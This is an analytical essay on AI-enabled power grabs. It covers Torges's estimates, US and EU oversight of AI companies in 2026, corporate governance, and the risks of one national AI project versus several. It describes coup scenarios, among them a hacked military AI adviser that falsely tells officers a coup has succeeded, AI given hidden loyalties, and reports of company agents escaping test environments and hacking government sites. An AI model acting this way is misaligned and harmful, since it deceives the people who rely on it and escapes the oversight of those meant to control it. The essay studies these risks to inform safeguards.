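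Forethought's report warns that the number of people needed to get past a government could fall to a handful of executives or officials. It estimates that if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by 2030, a company could run millions or even billions of copies. Someone with sole use of those copies could have them work on weapons, hacking or political strategy without involving employees who might object or tell a journalist.

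In one scenario, a company automates its own work, raises trillions of dollars, and spends the money on a huge number of factories and on robots that can do almost any job. Officials eventually move to split it into smaller firms, and the chief executive responds by ordering the robots to make an army of tiny drones. Like other routes that depend on factories, this plan works only if the government watches the industry grow for months or years and doesn't intervene until it is too late.

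In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. The paper is about AI that acts for itself, but a person with an obedient AI would also need either factories to make weapons or control over the army's existing ones.

In another of the report's scenarios, which requires no factories, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a few officers with access to the best hacking tools break into it. The adviser then tells everyone that a coup has already succeeded and that the rest of the army supports it. On Singh's account of coups, this could be more effective than seizing a radio station, because an adviser can speak to each officer privately and answer their doubts. Officers could protect themselves by checking with colleagues or using advisers from different companies.

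To prevent exclusive access, Cotra proposes that companies should have to sell any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and an outside body would check that they did both. She warns that we might have to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude if there are no such rules.

Selling every model would also arm criminals, at least until defenders had repaired their software. Forethought's report therefore proposes giving different people access to different abilities. Defenders of important systems would get hacking tools first, several government bodies would oversee weapons research, and advice on strategy would usually go to everyone, including opposition parties. This seems more practical than a single rule for every ability, although companies and officials would have to separate abilities that one general-purpose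 model combines.

### What Torges's estimates depend on

Torges estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people gain lasting control, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and obeys its controllers. The estimate includes cases in which a group sets the goals of the AI systems running the world and then steps back, but leaves out worlds in which power becomes concentrated without anyone deliberately seizing it. The limit of 25 applies to all the partners in a coalition combined, and Torges says a stricter limit, such as five people, would lower the figures.

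Company leaders acting alone account for about 8 points of that total. The two largest routes both involve a head of government. In one, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, which Torges gives a 2–10% chance. Autocrats face few checks at home and usually control their armies, but their countries are behind in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company.

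Nearly every route also requires the group's country to gain a decisive advantage over the others. The 23% already includes Torges's 70% chance of some country doing so, which in effect gives a dominant country about a one in three chance of ending up under fewer than 25 people. If everything else stays the same, the totals change in proportion to the 70%:

| Chance that a country gains a decisive advantage | Chance that fewer than 25 people gain control | Part that comes from company leaders alone |
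|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 10% |
| 70% (Torges's estimate) | 23% | 8% |
| 50% | 16% | 6% |
| 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 3% | 1% |

The totals in the lower rows are slightly too low, because the leaders of the most powerful states could also agree to rule together, which would not require one country to dominate the rest. All of these numbers rest on Torges's judgement, but the table is still useful for comparing disagreements. For example, someone who thinks nuclear deterrence will probably survive superintelligence might choose 30% instead of 70%, which would cut the total by more than half even if their estimate for coups stayed the same.

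### Whether governments can restrain AI companies

The events of 2026 provide some evidence about Torges's view that governments could usually stop a company from becoming too powerful.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Bove reports that the order banned foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States, and would have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The government said it feared hostile actors would get around the models' safeguards. It later let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and access to both models was back to normal by 1 July. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

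The government needed no new law, and it acted against a company worth almost $1 trillion whose chief executive had reportedly refused to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This is strong evidence that the American government can restrain a leading AI company today, but weaker evidence that it could restrain one with a superintelligence. Anthropic wanted customers, federal contracts and a successful stock market listing, and the government could threaten all three. A company preparing to seize power might not care about any of them. The government also knew which models to restrict because Anthropic had announced them, but a company with hostile plans would keep its best model secret.

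The government's other measures also focus mostly on models that companies intend to release. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the framework is a start toward workable regulation but objects that it is not mandatory. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, considers the result a licensing system in practice, since OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. A company that never planned to release a model might not have to show it to anyone.

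On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). The companies' own boards will handle the audits, and no public authority will receive reports or impose penalties (Görgen 2026, *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*). Officials may also let the industry set up a body to regulate itself (Daws 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). These rules would do little to stop a company that wanted to overthrow the government, because the company would be enforcing them on itself.

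Investigators have more power. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, had subpoenaed both companies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

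The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). For a company with sales of $50 billion a year, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion. That would matter to a business seeking profits, but not to someone who expected soon to be above the law. Some lawyers also argue that an exemption for research puts internal testing beyond the law's reach (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, October 2026). If they are right, the law would not cover the stage at which a secret bid for power would begin.

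AI companies' own failures suggest that governments may not notice a bid for dominance. Görgen writes that OpenAI's agents got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission in mid-2026, and that OpenAI did not confirm this until late September.

### Who controls the company

A chief executive who wanted to seize power might first have to overcome the company's own board and owners. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, October 2026) explains how Anthropic's filing to go public divides control between two small groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares, elects most of the board. The seven founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

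Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake in the company, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the holding company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended. Public shareholders will have almost no control.

This arrangement protects the company from investors who care only about profit, and it stops any one founder from deciding everything. But seven founders are far fewer than Torges's limit of 25, and voters elect neither the founders nor the trustees. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* objects more generally that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to control political power. A chief executive with the most powerful AI might outwit the board, make a deal with it or ignore it.

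OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned to the job five days later. The board could not run the company without its staff. If AI had done most of the work, the outcome would have depended on whose instructions the AI followed. The board of such a company could therefore rely on its legal powers only if the AI complied with them.

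### Who restrains a president

A government with the power to stop any company could also use that power to help one. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath 2026) argues that the June executive order relies on broad presidential discretion and is designed to avoid ordinary rule-making and court review. No law passed by Congress gives authority to the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump created to carry out the September agreement (Stan 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Officials with this much discretion could hold back one company's model because it posed a real danger, or because a competitor was friendlier to the president.

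If a president and a company formed an alliance, the company would no longer refuse the president's improper requests, and the government would no longer investigate the company. The president would bring the army and legal authority, and the company would bring the AI. One of Cotra's readers considers partial or full nationalization more likely than a company overpowering the state, and worries that after nationalization the executive branch would decide in detail what the most advanced AI was trained to do.

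A president allied with an AI company might never need a coup. Governments have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. Forethought's report warns that a president with cheap AI labour could investigate every opponent for minor offences while leaving supporters alone. The president might also depend less on the public for revenue. Governments funded by oil tend to be less accountable than those funded by their citizens' taxes, and a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies might become less accountable too.

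Some American institutions can act without the president's permission. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale expects hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). But passing a law requires the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and a court case could last longer than an intelligence explosion.

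The alliance might also break up from within. The president could arrest the company's leader once the government controlled the AI, and the leader could give the AI a hidden loyalty and use it against the president. Each would have reason to fear betrayal once the other no longer needed help. Forethought's report adds that a new ruler could replace even close supporters with AI. Generals and ministers who understood this would have a strong reason not to join.

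### One national project or several

Some people want the US government to combine the country's AI companies into a single project, like the one that built the atomic bomb. According to Forethought's report, this would make a coup easier. Nobody outside the project would have AI good enough to check the project's AI for hidden loyalties, and the project would have no competitors pushing it to share its best models. The army would also depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all its machines.

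To see how much several suppliers might help, suppose each one independently has a 10% chance of hiding a loyalty in its AI and supplies an equal share of an automated army.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that at least one hides a loyalty | Chance that more than half do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% |

Using five suppliers instead of one makes it very unlikely that hidden loyalties affect most of the army, but more likely that they affect some of it. If a fifth of the army were enough for a coup, five suppliers would be more dangerous than one. A few battalions have sometimes been enough in the past, but mainly because other soldiers hesitated, and machines from the other four suppliers might not. The benefit of having several suppliers would disappear if all five had used the same company's AI to design their systems, which the report identifies as a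 danger.

A single project would have advantages too. It could spend more on safety because it would not be racing domestic competitors, and it could better protect its models from foreign spies. Cotra notes that keeping several companies level makes the race closer, which leaves less time to make sure that AI stays under control. If the AI is obedient, as this question assumes, much of the safety advantage disappears and the danger of a coup matters more.

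People also disagree about whether company executives or heads of government are the greater danger. *AGI and World Government* favors having a government lead the first project to build human-level AI, because democracies, unlike companies, have long practice in limiting political power. But most of the risk in Torges's estimates involves a head of government. A national project under the president's direct control would protect the country from ambitious chief executives, but it would also give the AI to someone who already commands the army.

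A government could own the project without giving the president sole control. Forethought's report advises against a single project unless other dangers make it necessary. If one is necessary, the report recommends that Congress and the courts oversee it, that several companies sell access to its models, and that no official be able to direct it alone. Legislators would have to impose these conditions at the start, while they still had AI advisers about as good as the project's own.
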